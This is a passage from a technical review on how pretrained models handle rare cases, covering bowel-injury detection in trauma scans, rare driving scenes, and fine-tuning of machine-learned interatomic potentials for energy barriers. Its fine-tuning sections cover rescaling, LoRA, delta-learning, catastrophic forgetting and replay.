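Sensitivity is the share of patients with the injury whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. The main test set held 42 patients with a bowel injury and 58 who had an injured liver, spleen or kidney but no bowel injury. Raythatha and colleagues also measured specificity in 50 patients with nothing wrong in the abdomen.

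| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity, other organ injured | Specificity, healthy abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 90.5% | 32.8% | 84.0% |
| RadDINO | 78.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 73.8% | 55.2% | 96.0% |
| Transformer | 42.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Winning ensemble | 40.5% | 87.9% | 100% |

MedCLIP wrongly flagged a bowel injury in 16% of patients with healthy abdomens and 67% of those with another injured organ. A model trained on more balanced data may predict an injury too often in a population where few people have one, but this does not explain the difference between the two groups, since neither contained any bowel injuries. Bleeding from a torn liver leaves free fluid in the abdomen, as a bowel injury can, and a damaged spleen or kidney also changes the surrounding tissue. Raythatha and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is wrong but not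 which organ is affected, and call this organ confusion.

The 50 healthy patients came from the training data, which may have inflated the scores of the models trained on it. MedCLIP was not trained on that data, and its specificity fell just as much.

The further conclusion that task-specific training reduces the confusion has less support. The ensemble raised few false alarms, but it also missed 60% of the bowel injuries. A higher threshold for flagging an injury would produce both results even if the model were no better at telling the organs apart. On the main test set, sensitivity and specificity add up to 128 for the ensemble and 129 for both RadDINO and the convolutional network. The pretrained models also ranked injured patients above uninjured ones at least as reliably as the others did. The five models seem to differ mostly in how readily they flag an injury.

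Because bowel injuries are rare, most of MedCLIP's alarms in a hospital would be false. Among 1,000 trauma patients, about 23 would have a bowel injury. At the measured rates, MedCLIP would flag 21 of them along with 657 of the other 977, so about 3% of its alarms would be correct. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone without a bowel injury has another injured organ. A negative result would lower a patient's risk of having a bowel injury from 2.3% to about 0.7%, which might help doctors rule it out.

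Both pretrained models had learned mostly from chest images, and Raythatha and colleagues did not fine-tune them for abdominal injuries, so neither had a fair chance to use its training. The convolutional network had also been pretrained, on ordinary photographs. The study therefore compares different amounts of task-specific training and does not measure what pretraining contributes. Still, MedCLIP detected nine out of ten cases of a rare injury without having seen a labelled example, which is useful wherever missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm.

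### Rare situations on the road

The evidence that pretraining can help with rare cases is clearer in driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled a public dataset of 4,021 twenty-second recordings of unusual situations from Waymo's vehicles, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road. When they tested their selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules and a language model kept 0.1% of the miles. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03%.

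A model receives camera images and must plan the vehicle's path for the next five seconds. Since there may be several sensible responses, human raters gave three possible paths a score s from 0 to 10. The model's plan earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is its distance from a rated path as a multiple of the distance allowed. A plan within the allowed distance of a path rated 10 earns the full 10, and one 20% beyond it earns 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages over two moments and cannot fall below 4. That floor hides how bad the worst plans are, because a harmless oddity and a crash can both score 4.

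Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model of images and text, and trained it on different driving data. They tested each version on Waymo's rare situations:

| Driving data used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.59 |
| 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan | 7.74 |
| 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo | 7.95 |
| Both | 8.12 |
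| The path the vehicle actually took | 8.13 |

Training on ordinary driving in Japan, where cars drive on the left, produced 85% of the total improvement. Some of that gain must come from basic skills, such as staying in a lane and expressing a path in the required form. But adding the Japanese data to training on rare situations still raised the model's score from 7.95 to 8.12. A last round of training on fewer than 500 human-rated frames raised the score on a separate test set from 7.91 to 7.99, enough to lead Waymo's 2025 challenge.

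A language model is not essential for planning in rare driving situations. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later compared planners and found that the best one with a language model scored 8.079 and the best without one scored 8.043. On a subset of especially difficult scenes, every planner with a reported score did worse, usually by 0.6 to 1.3 points, so a gap on rare cases remains even among models trained for them.

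Pretraining can also help with rare cases while barely changing the average. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a driving model that first learned to answer questions about traffic scenes. This raised its overall score in simulated driving from 95.45 to 95.94, a difference that could easily be noise. But in scenes with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the score rose from 94.13 to 97.75, and collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. With collision counts this small, a difference at least this large in the pretrained model's favour would occur by chance about 9% of the time if both versions were equally safe.

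In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested models on rare scenes from a different dataset without further training. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a path. On a score that allows for several acceptable manoeuvres, three general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored between 3.57 and 4.18, and two conventional driving models scored 3.29 and 3.52. Alpamayo 2, a reasoning model built for driving, scored highest at 5.06. Most models averaged between 3 and 5, which corresponds to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

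Part of the remaining failure comes from a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its planned path, not from missing knowledge. In 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, the path departed from at least one action in the reasoning. When the two differed, the reasoning was usually right, and a simple program that carried it out typically produced a better path. Collecting more rare scenes would be an indirect way to fix this error.

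### Which failures recur across fields

In several fields, models handled a rare case better when their training data contained something that worked in a similar way, even if the case itself was missing. Ordinary Japanese driving helped with Waymo's rare situations, strong cyclones in one ocean helped with forecasts in another, and distorted crystals helped with surfaces. Chest images have less in common with an injured bowel. How often a concept appears in the training data therefore only partly predicts how well a model will handle it.

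Average scores can be misleading in medicine too. The winning models in the trauma competition averaged 0.85 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, but the retrained ensemble scored only 0.64 when every patient without a bowel injury had another injured organ. A useful test of rare cases therefore also needs common cases that resemble them.

The direction of the errors is less consistent across fields. Models of atoms and weather tend to predict values that are too small, but the trauma models that raised the most alarms made the opposite mistake, reporting a rare injury where there was a more common one. The baseline gap also varies. It has narrowed in forecasting, depends on the model's design in genomics, and is hard to measure in satellite imaging, where published scores for the same model differ by more than the gap itself. So far, planned paths that contradict a model's correct reasoning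 have appeared only in driving, where the model has to turn a written decision into a movement.

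## How fine-tuning corrects errors with few examples

A few labelled examples can correct a pretrained model for two reasons. The model's errors may follow a simple pattern, so changing very few parameters removes many of them. It may also have learned useful features in pretraining, so it needs new labels only to combine those features correctly. Softening is the best-studied simple pattern, but in the experiments on atoms, reusing learned features seems to account for more of the improvement.

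### Rescaling the energy

Let Ê(r) be the energy that a softened potential predicts for atoms at positions r. The simplest correction multiplies it by a constant c:

E_new(r) = c Ê(r)

Since c does not depend on the positions, taking the slope gives

F_new = −∇ᵣ[c Ê(r)] = c F̂

One number therefore rescales every force. The value of c that gives the smallest squared force error over a set of labels is

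c = Σᵢ FᵢF̂ᵢ / Σᵢ F̂ᵢ²

where the Fᵢ are the DFT force components and the F̂ᵢ are the predicted ones. With a single component this reduces to F/F̂, so in principle one label is enough. A configuration of N atoms supplies 3N components, which averages out some of the scatter.

Deng and colleagues froze all of CHGNet's parameters, added a scaling factor c with a starting value of 1, and trained only c on one high-energy configuration of the lithium compound Li₂B₃PO₈. On 100 other configurations from the same DFT simulation, the slope of predicted against true forces rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström. Since the new slope is c times the old one, training must have set c to about 1.12.

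A single label moved the slope three-quarters of the way to 1 but reduced the force error by only 13%, so Deng and colleagues' claim that one label "solves" softening is roughly true only of the tilt. They estimate that rescaling would reduce the force error by about 15% for 1,000 other compounds. When they instead trained all of CHGNet's parameters on ten configurations, the error fell by 34%, to 0.125, so most of that improvement must come from something other than rescaling.

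The test configurations were hot crystals rather than transition states, and rescaling would correct less of the error in a badly underestimated barrier. Rescaling multiplies every energy difference by c, so with c = 1.12, a predicted barrier of 0.30 electronvolts becomes 0.34. If the true barrier is 0.60 electronvolts, the error only falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

Rescaling also cannot move the valleys and passes of the energy surface, because the predicted force stays zero wherever it was zero before. If the model predicts a valley that does not exist, or ranks two structures in the wrong order, no positive value of c will fix the error. Correcting such errors requires changing the model itself or adding a second model to it.

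### What each method changes

Researchers use four main methods to make larger corrections.

| Method | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All parameters | Nothing |
| Frozen layers | The upper layers | The lower layers |
| Low-rank updates | Small matrices added to the existing layers | The original parameters |
| Delta-learning | A separate model of the remaining error | The whole pretrained model |

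Full fine-tuning continues the original training of the parameters θ, with the loss L now taken over the new examples:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) that stable fine-tuning required a lower learning rate and heavier averaging of the parameters over successive steps than training from scratch did. Without these changes, a few new examples can push the model far from its pretrained state.

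A potential's lower layers turn the positions and elements around each atom into a list of numbers, called features. The upper layers combine these features, and a final readout converts the result into an energy. If the features are already good, fine-tuning can freeze the lower layers and train only the upper ones.

Low-rank updates, often called LoRA, leave each large matrix of parameters W in place and add the product of two thin ones:

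W_new = W + BA

If W has 128 rows and 128 columns, it contains 16,384 numbers. With a rank of 4, B has 128 rows and 4 columns and A has 4 rows and 128 columns, so training adjusts only 1,024 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model's predictions are unchanged when fine-tuning begins. In a medium-sized MACE model, rank-4 updates amount to about 3% of the parameters.

Developers of large language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory. Interatomic potentials are small enough that saving memory hardly matters, but LoRA also limits how much a small dataset can change the model. That may explain why low-rank updates and a related method beat full fine-tuning on ten small molecules in *Magnitude-Modulated Equivariant Adapter for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025). The comparison covered errors in energies and forces, but not in energy barriers.

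Delta-learning leaves the pretrained model alone and adds a correction:

E(r) = Ê(r) + E_Δ(r)

The second model learns E_Δ from the differences between DFT energies and the pretrained predictions. Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, used a Gaussian process, which bases its correction on similarity to the labelled examples:

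E_Δ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ describes the surroundings of atom i in the new structure, xⱼ describes a stored example, and wⱼ is a fitted weight. The similarity k is close to 1 for nearly identical surroundings and close to 0 for very different ones. The correction therefore fades for surroundings unlike those in the new data, leaving the pretrained prediction unchanged. Refitting takes little computing, so a user can update the correction after every new label. Pitfield and colleagues used the correction to find the lowest-energy structures of silver sulfide clusters and of sulfur on silver surfaces, so their test did not cover the energy barriers between structures.

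Tompa and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods, including full fine-tuning, two ways of freezing layers and low-rank updates, on training sets of 5 to 950,000 configurations. Most beat training from scratch. The quality of the pretrained model, the training settings and the handling of reference energies often mattered more than the choice of method.

### Reference energies

Reference energies are the energies of isolated atoms, one for each element, and they make up most of a structure's total energy. They also differ between versions of DFT. For a compound with a fixed composition, switching versions therefore adds a roughly constant amount b to every energy. A constant has no slope:

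−∇ᵣ[E(r) + b] = −∇ᵣE(r)

A constant offset b in the energies changes neither the forces nor the barriers, since a barrier is the difference between two energies that both contain b. But it can make the energy error look very large. Tompa and colleagues recommend resetting the reference energies before fine-tuning, so that the model does not have to learn the offset.

A large fall in energy error may thus be weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. *A Pre-trained Deep Potential Model for Sulfide Solid Electrolytes* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on 20 configurations of one compound cut the average energy error from 162.65 to 3.44 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The original predictions had an obvious bias, and removing it probably accounts for much of the gain. Fine-tuning still reduced the number of labels needed, because a model fine-tuned on 60 configurations did better than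 one trained from scratch on 760. All 40 test configurations came from the same pool as the training data, so the test mostly covered states like those in training.

### Why learned features save labels

Suppose that a model's energy is a weighted sum of fixed features, added up over the atoms:

E = Σᵢ w · φ(xᵢ)

The features φ(xᵢ) describe the surroundings of atom i, and w is a list of weights. If pretraining has supplied 128 good features, fine-tuning has to find only 128 weights. One DFT calculation on 50 atoms gives 151 numbers, one energy and 150 force components. Many of these carry overlapping information, so one configuration won't be enough, but a few dozen might be. A model trained from scratch also has to learn the features, which can involve millions of parameters.

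Features may also transfer to structures that are missing from the pretraining data, as they seem to do from distorted crystals to surfaces. The data do not include the whole transition state, but they may include some of its stretched bonds in other structures.

In *Fine-tuning foundation models of materials interatomic potentials with frozen transfer learning*, Radova, Stark and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MACE-MP on data for hydrogen on copper, varying the number of frozen layers to test how much of the pretrained model to keep. With few labels, training only the readout gave no advantage over training from scratch, so the pretrained features needed some adjustment. Accuracy improved as they unfroze the layers just below the readout, then levelled off. Training all the parameters gave about the same accuracy as leaving the lower layers frozen.

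Freezing therefore reduced the computing needed for training, but the saving in labels came from the pretrained starting point.

### Hydrogen on copper

When a hydrogen molecule hits a copper surface, it usually bounces off. Occasionally it splits, and its two atoms stick to the metal. Radova and colleagues used an existing dataset of 4,230 configurations from simulations of such collisions. A MACE model fine-tuned on 664 of them, with its lower layers frozen, was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 3,376. Chepkasov and colleagues report an even larger reduction in the data needed for gold surfaces, where 40 labels worked as well as 2,000.

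Radova and colleagues tested the rare event directly by computing the path along which the molecule splits on four copper surfaces. The original MACE-MP severely underestimated the energy barriers. It also predicted energy valleys along the path that do not exist in DFT, an error that rescaling the energy could not have fixed. After fine-tuning on only 10% of the data, about 330 configurations, the false valleys disappeared and the barriers matched the reference values well.

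They then simulated 10,000 collisions for each set of conditions and counted how often the molecule split. MACE-MP overestimated the probability of splitting, most of all for slow molecules, where the barrier matters most. The model fine-tuned on 10% of the data gave results close to those of the model trained on all of it. Even at the collision energies where the results visibly differed, the difference was less than 10%. The copper was at 925 K, hotter than in the simulations that produced the training data, so the test also required some extrapolation.

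These results look better than a new user should expect, for two reasons. First, active learning with other models had already added the rare events to the training pool, so Radova and colleagues needed only a sample of it. Someone without such a pool would have to find the reactive configurations first. Second, the copper labels came from a different version of DFT than MACE-MP's original training data, so some of what fine-tuning corrected may have been this difference in labels rather than a failure on rare events.

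The advantage of fine-tuning also shrinks with more labelled data. On a titanium alloy, fine-tuning was better than training the same model from scratch when data were scarce, but the two performed similarly when trained on more than 40% of the 8,507 configurations. Those tests covered elasticity, vibrations and errors on crystals and liquids, none of which involves crossing an energy barrier.

On the copper data, delta-learning was less accurate than training from scratch, except with the smallest training sets. It may have done poorly partly because Radova and colleagues used a small new neural network for the correction, which had no pretrained features. The error left after subtracting the pretrained prediction may also be as complicated as the energy itself, and so no easier to learn. Pitfield and colleagues had more success with a different kind of correction and a different goal, so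 it remains unclear how well delta-learning works in general.

### Five potentials and seven materials

In *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy*, Hänseroth and colleagues fine-tuned five potentials (MACE, GRACE, SevenNet, MatterSim and ORB), because a single one might happen to fine-tune well. They used seven materials, including a solution, an organic crystal and a battery material. For each material, they took 2,000 configurations at regular intervals from a DFT simulation, without choosing them for difficulty.

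Fine-tuning reduced force errors by 81–89% on average, from 0.15–0.45 to 0.02–0.07 electronvolts per ångström. The five potentials ended up about equally accurate, although their errors had differed widely before. Energy errors fell by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but Hänseroth and colleagues treat forces as the better measure because energies depend so much on the version of DFT.

These force errors come from ordinary simulation frames that the researchers had kept out of training, so they measure accuracy on typical states. Separate simulations and path calculations tested slower and rarer processes:

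- **Lithium silicide.** The pretrained models made lithium diffuse too slowly, the opposite of what softening would produce. Fine-tuning corrected this too.
- **Two solid acids.** Protons move through these crystals partly by way of molecular rotations that take several hundred trillionths of a second, so short DFT simulations contain few of them. Every fine-tuned model correctly predicted which crystal conducts protons faster. Many of the pretrained models did not.
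- **Molybdenum disulfide.** The pretrained models put the barrier for a sulfur atom's jump into a row of vacancies far too low. Four of the five fine-tuned models reproduced the DFT energies along the path, but SevenNet did not.

Hänseroth and colleagues count SevenNet's result as one failure in 35 attempts. For rare events, one in five is a better description, because it covers only the attempts on molybdenum disulfide, the material they included for its high barriers. Fine-tuning reduced SevenNet's force errors on this material too, so better forces on typical frames did not guarantee a correct barrier.

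A model can also need more labels to predict rare events correctly than to reach good average accuracy. *Li-P-S Electrolyte Materials as a Benchmark for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) found that 25 structures of one electrolyte were enough to reduce energy and force errors, and that adding more helped little. Chepkasov and colleagues report that in a later study by the Hänseroth group, 600 frames from a DFT simulation were too few to recover the barrier for the sulfur jump, but 2,000 were enough.

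The later study, *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning*, shows that the source of the configurations mattered as well as the number. It used universal potentials to run the simulations and DFT only to label the results. Softening helps here because a potential with low barriers visits high-energy configurations more often. But fine-tuning on 2,000 configurations from the older MACE-MP-0 did not correct the barrier, while fine-tuning on 2,000 from a newer MACE model did. Three rounds of fine-tuning, with the improved model generating each new batch, corrected it with only 600 labels in total.

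### Lithium in solid electrolytes

The third main test concerns lithium ions hopping through solid electrolytes, which could replace the liquid in today's batteries. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran hot simulations of three electrolytes with MACE-MP-0 and selected about 200 configurations for DFT. Chepkasov and colleagues give the errors before and after fine-tuning:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
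| Energies along the lithium hop | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Diffusion coefficient | 60.8% | 13.2% |

Both quantities depend directly on the hops, so the test included the event of interest. But these materials conduct lithium well, so hops must be fairly common in a hot simulation. The result is less informative about events too rare to appear even in such a simulation.

The remaining error is large enough to matter at room temperature. If a barrier of 0.30 electronvolts is predicted 22.8% too low, the predicted hopping rate at 300 K is about 14 times too high. If the barrier is 10.7% too low, the rate is about 3.5 times too high. Diffusion coefficients from simulations at higher temperatures can be more accurate, because barrier errors have less effect there.

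Fine-tuning matched training from scratch with half as many configurations, a smaller reduction in data than the fivefold one for copper. It improved stability more. Models fine-tuned on just 10 configurations ran stable simulations at high temperature, while models trained from scratch on 800 did not. A plausible reason is that the pretrained model already described atoms that come too close together reasonably well, and a small dataset may not include such cases.

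A more direct approach is to train on the transition states themselves. *High-Throughput NEB for Li-Ion Conductor Discovery via Fine-Tuned CHGNet Potential* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CHGNet on DFT calculations of these states made its predicted energy barriers more accurate, including on a separate test set. However, the reference values came from DFT energies at transition states that CHGNet had located, so they would not reveal errors in those locations.

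Fine-tuned universal potentials also run more slowly than small specialised ones. On copper, Radova and colleagues' fine-tuned model took 390 milliseconds to compute the forces, compared with 60 for the model trained from scratch. They therefore used the fine-tuned model to label 2,200 configurations for training a much simpler model, which took only 23 milliseconds and predicted similar splitting probabilities. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used the same approach for their electrolytes, but for one electrolyte the simpler model's diffusion coefficient differed from the fine-tuned model's by 54%.

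### When there is less to correct

Fine-tuning does not always bring a predicted energy barrier closer to the reference value. In *Comparing fine-tuning strategies for machine learning force fields in lithium-ion diffusion*, Alghamdi, de Angelis and colleagues (2025) studied lithium moving through lithium fluoride, a compound that forms inside batteries. A MACE model with broader pretraining than MACE-MP-0 gave a barrier of 0.22 electronvolts before fine-tuning and 0.20 after fine-tuning on 300 labels, compared with a reference value of 0.24. The reference came from another machine-learned potential, trained on more than 40,000 configurations, so a difference of 0.02 may mean little, but the 300 labels brought no visible improvement for this barrier.

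Better pretraining data can prevent much of the same error. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (Guo, Gui and Wang, 2026) tested potentials without fine-tuning on lithium and sodium hops in battery cathodes. MACE's average barrier error was 0.312 electronvolts when it was trained only on relaxations. The error fell to 0.148 with a wider range of relaxations and to 0.089 with the distorted and heated structures of OMat24. Similarly, *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that an older SevenNet model overestimated lithium diffusion in 16 electrolytes because of softening, while a newer one agreed well with DFT.

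The best models in Guo and colleagues' test, from the Orb-v3 family, had errors of 0.075 to 0.111 electronvolts. Bheemaguli and colleagues had found an error of 0.336 electronvolts for an Orb-v3 model, but they tested a wider range of materials. Guo and colleagues used 44 cases in well-known types of cathode and excluded calculations that failed. Screening candidates of a familiar type may therefore need little fine-tuning, but this may not hold for unusual materials. Extra labels can still be worthwhile for predicting a room-temperature rate in a particular material, because the rate is so sensitive to the barrier.

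## What fine-tuning can damage or leave wrong

Fine-tuning changes parameters that a model also uses for everything else it learned in pretraining, so correcting its predictions for one material can make its predictions for others worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning can also leave errors in place, especially when the flawed model generated the new training examples. A low error on held-out examples of the new material does not rule out either problem.

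### How forgetting happens

A universal potential uses the same layers to compute the features of every material, so an update that improves the predicted forces on gold also changes the predictions for oxides. The fine-tuning loss is computed only on the new examples, so it doesn't measure whether predictions for other materials get worse.

That damage depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Pretraining ends near a minimum of the loss on the original data, where the slope is close to zero. If fine-tuning then moves each parameter θᵢ by an amount Δᵢ, and we ignore interactions between parameters, the loss on the original data rises by roughly

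½ Σᵢ hᵢ Δᵢ²

where hᵢ measures how sharply that loss bends as θᵢ changes. Moving a parameter with a small hᵢ does little harm, while the same move in a parameter with a large hᵢ can ruin the old predictions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on SevenNet-0 in *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They estimated each parameter's importance from how strongly the original loss responds to it, then added random noise to the parameters. Evenly spread noise began to reduce the model's accuracy on its original data at a size of about 0.01. When they directed the same total amount of noise mainly at unimportant parameters, the model stayed accurate up to about 0.1.

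They then fine-tuned the model on configurations of the solid electrolyte Li₆PS₅Cl. Ordinary fine-tuning fitted this compound well but made the model's energy and force predictions worse for 126 other electrolytes with the same type of crystal structure. Two common precautions did not prevent this forgetting. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the parameter changes small, but the loss on the original data still rose a lot, so some of those changes must have been harmful. Training only the output layers left relatively high losses on both the old and the new data, probably because all materials share those layers too.

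### Gold surfaces

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both the benefit and the damage of fine-tuning on gold in *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces*. They started from a small version of MACE-MP-0, which was trained on bulk crystals, and used an existing set of 2,545 gold surface configurations. They kept the last 545 for testing because the original researchers had added configurations in an order that made the later ones hard to predict from the earlier ones.

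Fine-tuning on 40 configurations cut the energy error by about 70% and halved the force error. A model trained from scratch on 2,000 configurations was no better than models fine-tuned on 40 to 200. To measure forgetting, Hwang and colleagues retested a model fine-tuned on all 2,000 configurations on the bulk crystals from pretraining. The table gives errors in millielectronvolts (meV).

| Model | Bulk energy (meV/atom) | Bulk force (meV/Å) | Gold energy (meV/atom) | Gold force (meV/Å) |
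|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11 | 73 | 12 | 55 |
| Fine-tuned on gold | 302 | 216 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Fine-tuned on gold and bulk data together | 27 | 111 | 2.8 | 28 |

Fine-tuning on gold alone raised the energy error on bulk crystals 27-fold but only tripled the force error. Part of the energy error is therefore probably a shift in the reference energies of other elements, which the gold data do not constrain. Such a shift cannot explain the larger force error, so the model must also have lost some of what it had learned about the shape of the energy surface.

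Fine-tuning on gold also worsened predictions for the metals most similar to it. On 54 surfaces of silver, copper, platinum and iridium, the error in surface energy rose from 27 to 88 meV per square ångström, and nearly all the predictions were too low. Joint training on gold and bulk data reduced the error to 16, so the model could apply some of what it learned from gold to the other metals when the old data was included.

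Even ordinary fine-tuning preserved some of what the model had learned in pretraining. The gold data contained no two atoms closer than 2.21 ångströms. For pairs closer than about 1.8 ångströms, the model trained from scratch predicted erratic energies, while the fine-tuned model still modelled them realistically. On surfaces of bismuth vanadate, the model trained from scratch made 13 force errors above 4 electronvolts per ångström, compared with two for the pretrained model and three for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can therefore be safer than training from scratch, even though it causes forgetting.

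Tompa and colleagues suspect that early reports overstated the problem because they relied on wrong reference energies, unstable training settings and older, weaker pretrained models such as MACE-MP-0. But even with better models and settings, only the methods that included replay consistently preserved accuracy outside the new task.

### Replay and what it costs

Replay mixes some of the original training data into fine-tuning. In the version that Hwang and colleagues used, the old and new data share the layers that compute features, but each has its own output layers, called a head. Training minimises a combined loss,

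L = L_new(θ_shared, θ_new) + w L_old(θ_shared, θ_old)

where w sets the weight of the old data. A change to the shared parameters that harms the old predictions now raises the loss, so training tends to avoid it. Each head can also keep its own reference energies, which helps when the old and new labels come from different versions of DFT. Hwang and colleagues warn, though, that mismatched DFT settings can still make the predictions inconsistent.

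Hwang and colleagues replayed 200,000 bulk configurations alongside 2,000 of gold, which made training take roughly 100 times as long. Kim and colleagues drew one batch of old data for each equally large batch of new data, which only doubled the training time. The increase in training time depends mainly on how much old data the model trains on in each pass over the new data.

Replay can also limit accuracy on the new material. In *Barocaloric phase transformation from data efficient fine-tuning of machine learned interatomic potentials*, Hedin and Klarbring (2026) fine-tuned a MACE model on ammonium sulfate, whose crystal structure changes with temperature. When they used ten configurations, the force error was 35 meV per ångström with replay and 37 without. Beyond about 200 configurations, the model with replay stopped improving, while the model without it kept improving. For a rare event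 with only a few dozen labels, replay may therefore add computing time but reduce accuracy very little.

The choice of old data affects how much the model forgets. When Kim and colleagues replayed only compounds containing lithium, the model forgot noticeably more about other materials. Because users may not have the original data, Tompa and colleagues tested replay with labels from the pretrained model, which works with any sufficiently varied set of structures. This also preserved accuracy outside the new data, but it presumably preserves the pretrained model's mistakes too, since the labels contain them.

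Replay does not protect materials that the replayed data cover poorly. In Kim and colleagues' simulations of lithium nitride, the model fine-tuned with replay pulled lithium atoms to within about 1 ångström of each other, which does not happen in DFT. Its parameters had moved about as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation limits such movement by adding a penalty to the loss:

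L = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here Fᵢ is the estimated importance of parameter i, calculated once from the original data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same form as the estimate of forgetting given earlier, with Fᵢ in place of hᵢ. Used alone, the penalty barely increased training time but preserved energies less well than replay for some nitrides and oxides. Combining it with replay prevented the false lithium bonds and gave the best overall results, with about the same amount of computation as replay alone.

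### Averaging the old and new models

Researchers working on image recognition found similar problems earlier. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with training only a new output layer. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in the new training data, but 7 points less accurate on images from a different distribution. They attribute this loss to the new output layer starting with random parameters, which leads to large early corrections that distort the features beneath it. Training the output layer first and then the whole model gave better results on both kinds of images.

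Kim and colleagues' result with frozen layers seems to contradict this, but the two tests differ. The image models received a new output layer for a new task, and the researchers then tested them on variations of that task. A universal potential still needs its output layers for the old materials, so protecting the features beneath them is not enough.

Another remedy from 2022 needs no old data at all. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

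θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

This raised accuracy on five altered versions of the ImageNet test by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points.

The estimate of forgetting suggests why averaging the old and new parameters can work so well. If the loss on the old data grows with the square of the distance from the old parameters, moving halfway to the new ones causes only a quarter of the forgetting. If the loss on the new data grows the same way around the new parameters, the halfway model also keeps three-quarters of the improvement. These approximations hold only when fine-tuning moves the parameters a short distance. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tompa and colleagues included this averaging in their comparisons of potentials, so its effect on energy barriers remains an open question.

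### Errors that come from the new data

The examples chosen for fine-tuning can introduce errors even when a model retains everything from pretraining. Fine-tuning on relaxation data can reintroduce softening in a model that had lost it, and even a random selection of new examples can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on configurations from a poorly conducting electrolyte at moderate temperature produced models in which lithium moved too slowly. Fine-tuning on better data also doesn't always remove an existing bias. Two AI weather models still forecast cyclone winds that were too weak after fine-tuning on operational analyses.

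The risk is greatest when a universal potential is fine-tuned on configurations that it generated itself. DFT can supply the right energy and forces for each configuration in the dataset, but it cannot add configurations that the potential never generated.

Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid containing dissolved lithium and cobalt. They compared two ways of collecting about 50 configurations from five nanoseconds of simulation:

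- **One pass.** The universal potential, a version of MACE-MP-0, ran five separate simulations of one nanosecond each. The researchers labelled snapshots with DFT and fine-tuned the model on them.
- **Repeated rounds.** The universal potential ran the first nanosecond only. After each nanosecond, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the data collected so far, and the new model continued the simulation.

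On 22 separately generated structures, the universal potential had an energy error of 21.2 meV per atom. Fine-tuning with one-pass data collection lowered the error to 10.2 meV per atom, and fine-tuning with repeated rounds of collection lowered it to 5.8. Force errors were almost the same for the two methods, so comparing forces alone would not have revealed the difference.

Each final model then ran one nine-nanosecond simulation. In the one-pass model's simulation, hydrogen atoms twice broke away from oxygen and joined chlorine, which Wong and Yang identify as fictitious reactions. For about six nanoseconds, cobalt also had three chlorine neighbours instead of the expected four. No bonds broke in the simulation by the model from repeated rounds. One simulation per model is a small sample for rare reactions, but the models' energy errors also differed in the separate tests.

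The universal potential made bonds such as oxygen–hydrogen too flexible, so its simulations produced too wide a range of bond lengths. After fine-tuning on only ten configurations, the model's simulations sampled a narrower range that the universal potential had not covered well. Later rounds could then correct the model in the region where it would run. A longer simulation with the universal potential could not replace these rounds, because the resulting model did well in its own simulations but had an error of 12.3 meV per atom on the separate structures.

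Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the false reactions, because both models were fine-tuned with 30,000 replay structures. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning did not remove every error. In the better model's long simulation, a cluster of lithium, cobalt and three chlorine atoms formed that was absent from the training data, and the model underestimated the forces on the chlorine atoms. Wong and Yang recommend combining several independent simulations with at least two rounds of fine-tuning.

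### The sulfur jump in molybdenum disulfide

*Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* tests fine-tuning more directly on a rare event, the sulfur jump, which has a barrier of about 0.8 electronvolts. The researchers fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 on configurations from different sources, all labelled with DFT, and checked whether each fine-tuned model reproduced the DFT energies along the jump.

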